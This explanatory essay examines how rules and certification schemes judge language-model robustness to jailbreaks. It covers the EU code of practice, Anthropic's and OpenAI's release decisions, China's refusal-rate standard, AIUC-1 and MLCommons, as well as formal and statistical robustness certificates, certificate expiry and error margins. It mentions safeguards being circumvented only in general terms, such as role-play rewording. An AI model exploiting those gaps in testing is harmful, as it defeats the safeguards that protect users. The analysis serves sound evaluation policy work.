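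The European Commission describes the EU's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. Its chapter on serious risks, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks. Each developer defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and justifies how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, partly in case someone gets around the safeguards. The code therefore requires measurement but lets the developer choose the limit. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

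Developers' own frameworks also leave release decisions to people's judgement, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes how the two companies made these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for its scaling policy judged whether risks and safeguards were acceptable, and their decision then went to the board and an independent trust. At OpenAI, an advisory group made a recommendation on whether the safeguards were sufficient, which the company's leaders could accept or reject.

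China's national standard for generative AI services sets pass marks. According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, at least 90% of a service's answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that call for refusal. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It is formally a recommendation, but it becomes obligatory in practice when regulators refer to it. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

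These limits appear to concern ordinary refusal more than resistance to jailbreaks. Their precision can also make the test seem more accurate than it is. A service that wrongly answers 6% of the questions it should refuse would pass the 300-question test about 28% of the time, and one that wrongly answers 4% would fail about 15% of the time.

BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers private certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, based on adversarial testing and a structured audit. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, reports that an agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it is certified. *What is AIUC-1*, by the voice AI company ElevenLabs, adds that the standard produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. These rates are more useful to a buyer than the certificate alone, though Sensiba and ElevenLabs both have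 a commercial interest in the scheme.

| Rule or scheme | Requirement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate level" of robustness | Judgement |
| EU ban on sexual abuse imagery | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | Judgement |
| EU code of practice | "Sufficiently robust" safeguards and measurable risk tiers | Judgement, with the developer's own limits |
| Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 | Acceptable risk and sufficient safeguards | Judgement |
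| China's standard | At least 90% acceptable answers and 95% correct refusals | Number |
| AIUC-1 | An audit and adversarial tests by category | Numbers and an auditor's judgement |
| MLCommons | Violation rate, mostly relative to a reference | Grade |

None of these rules and schemes is presented as marking a natural boundary between robust and brittle models. A phrase such as "sufficiently robust" would be easy to apply if models fell into two classes, but on a continuum it leaves officials to choose a limit when they decide a particular case. This lets them consider the likely harm and how the developer releases the model. But two officials may decide similar cases differently, and a developer can't know in advance what will be enough.

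### Certificates that prove a bound

In research on neural networks, a robustness certificate is usually a mathematical guarantee rather than a pass mark. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) defines two kinds. A network is locally robust at a given input if every input within a distance ε of it gets the same label. A verification program either proves this or produces a counterexample. A proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs within that distance, including ones no attacker has thought of.

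The time needed for a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the network. One exact method can handle aircraft collision-avoidance networks with around 300 neurons, whereas language models have billions of parameters. Levy and colleagues consider such proofs impractical for modern language models.

A statistical certificate estimates the share of inputs within distance ε of the original that keep the same label. Levy and colleagues tested such a method against exact results on small networks, and its error was at most 1%. It took under 16 minutes on problems that the exact method hadn't finished after 24 hours. They then applied it to language models that classify sentiment, using up to 1,000 versions of each sentence with some words replaced by similar ones. Robustness differed between models, between kinds of change, and between categories within the same task.

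An estimate of this kind suits accidental changes, such as typing errors, better than attacks. If 99.9% of nearby sentences are safe, an accidental change will seldom produce an unsafe one, but an attacker can search for one. A guarantee about similar wording also would not cover most jailbreaks, which lie outside any small distance ε because a role-play can replace nearly every word of a request.

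A proof also doesn't show that robust models are a category. For a fixed distance ε, a model either has the certificate or doesn't, but someone chose ε, and the largest distance at which a proof succeeds varies by degree. A certificate does define precisely what it covers. The test conditions for a pass mark can be defined just as precisely, but the mark reflects results on a sample, and it is evidence about other attacks only if they resemble the ones tested.

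### How long a result stays valid

A model can become easier to attack even if its weights don't change, because attackers keep learning. If better attacks doubled the odds of success against a model every six months, one certified at a 5% attack success rate would reach 9.5% after six months, 17% after a year and 77% after three years. It would exceed a 15% limit in less than 11 months.

Validity periods differ widely. AI CERTS's *UL 3115* describes a three-year certificate for AI products from the safety company UL, with yearly checks. AIUC-1 is updated every quarter, according to Sensiba. Under the EU code, developers should update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if new developments undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They also have to describe in advance the conditions under which those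 reasons would no longer hold. MLCommons requires anyone who quotes a grade to give the benchmark's version and the date they looked it up.

For jailbreaks, three years between full tests seems too long, although the yearly check helps if it includes new attacks. A fixed schedule isn't enough on its own, because a single new technique can suddenly raise attack success rates. The EU code, which combines a schedule with early updates, is the most sensible of these approaches.

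Even if models fall into two classes, certifiers have to measure the boundary between them again whenever the test changes. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against robust models and 40% of the time against brittle ones, and better attacks then double the odds of success three times. The rates become 14% and 84%. The classes are as distinct as before, but the best cut-off in a test of 100 prompts moves from about 14 successful attacks to about 49. A certifier who kept the old limit of 15% would now wrongly fail a third of the robust models.

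If robustness is a continuum, there is no boundary between robust and non-robust models for the limit to follow, and the certifier should normally leave the limit unchanged when attacks get stronger. If a 5% limit reflected the most harm that society could accept, stronger attacks don't make a 10% limit acceptable. More models will fail because they have become less safe to use, though developers may not welcome this.

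### Bands and margins of error

With graded bands, a model just beyond an edge drops one grade instead of losing its certificate, so nearly identical models are treated less differently than under a pass/fail limit. But the five MLCommons grades still have four edges, and a buyer who accepts only Good or better turns one of them into a pass mark.

Adding a margin of error helps more. If a model gives 14 harmful responses to 100 prompts, a 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 8.5% to 22%. On the MLCommons scale, with a reference rate of exactly 10%, an honest grade would be "Good, possibly Fair". A certifier who has to give a verdict can use three outcomes:

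- **Pass:** 8 or fewer harmful responses, which puts the whole interval below 15%.
- **Fail:** 22 or more, which puts the whole interval above 15%.
- **Undecided:** 9 to 21, in which case the model takes a longer test.

If every model has a true rate of 2% or 40%, a short test will leave almost none undecided, so allowing a third outcome adds almost no work. The test will leave a model with a true rate of 14% undecided about 93% of the time. The certifier therefore concentrates its effort on the models that a short test can't classify, and it doesn't need to know beforehand whether robustness is a category or a continuum.

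The interval accounts only for the random choice of prompts, not for the judge's errors or attacks missing from the test, so the true uncertainty is larger. A certifier can account for the judge's errors by checking some verdicts by hand. For attacks not yet invented, it can at best set a stricter limit than the harm alone would justify, as the EU code does with its safety margin, and test again when new attacks appear.
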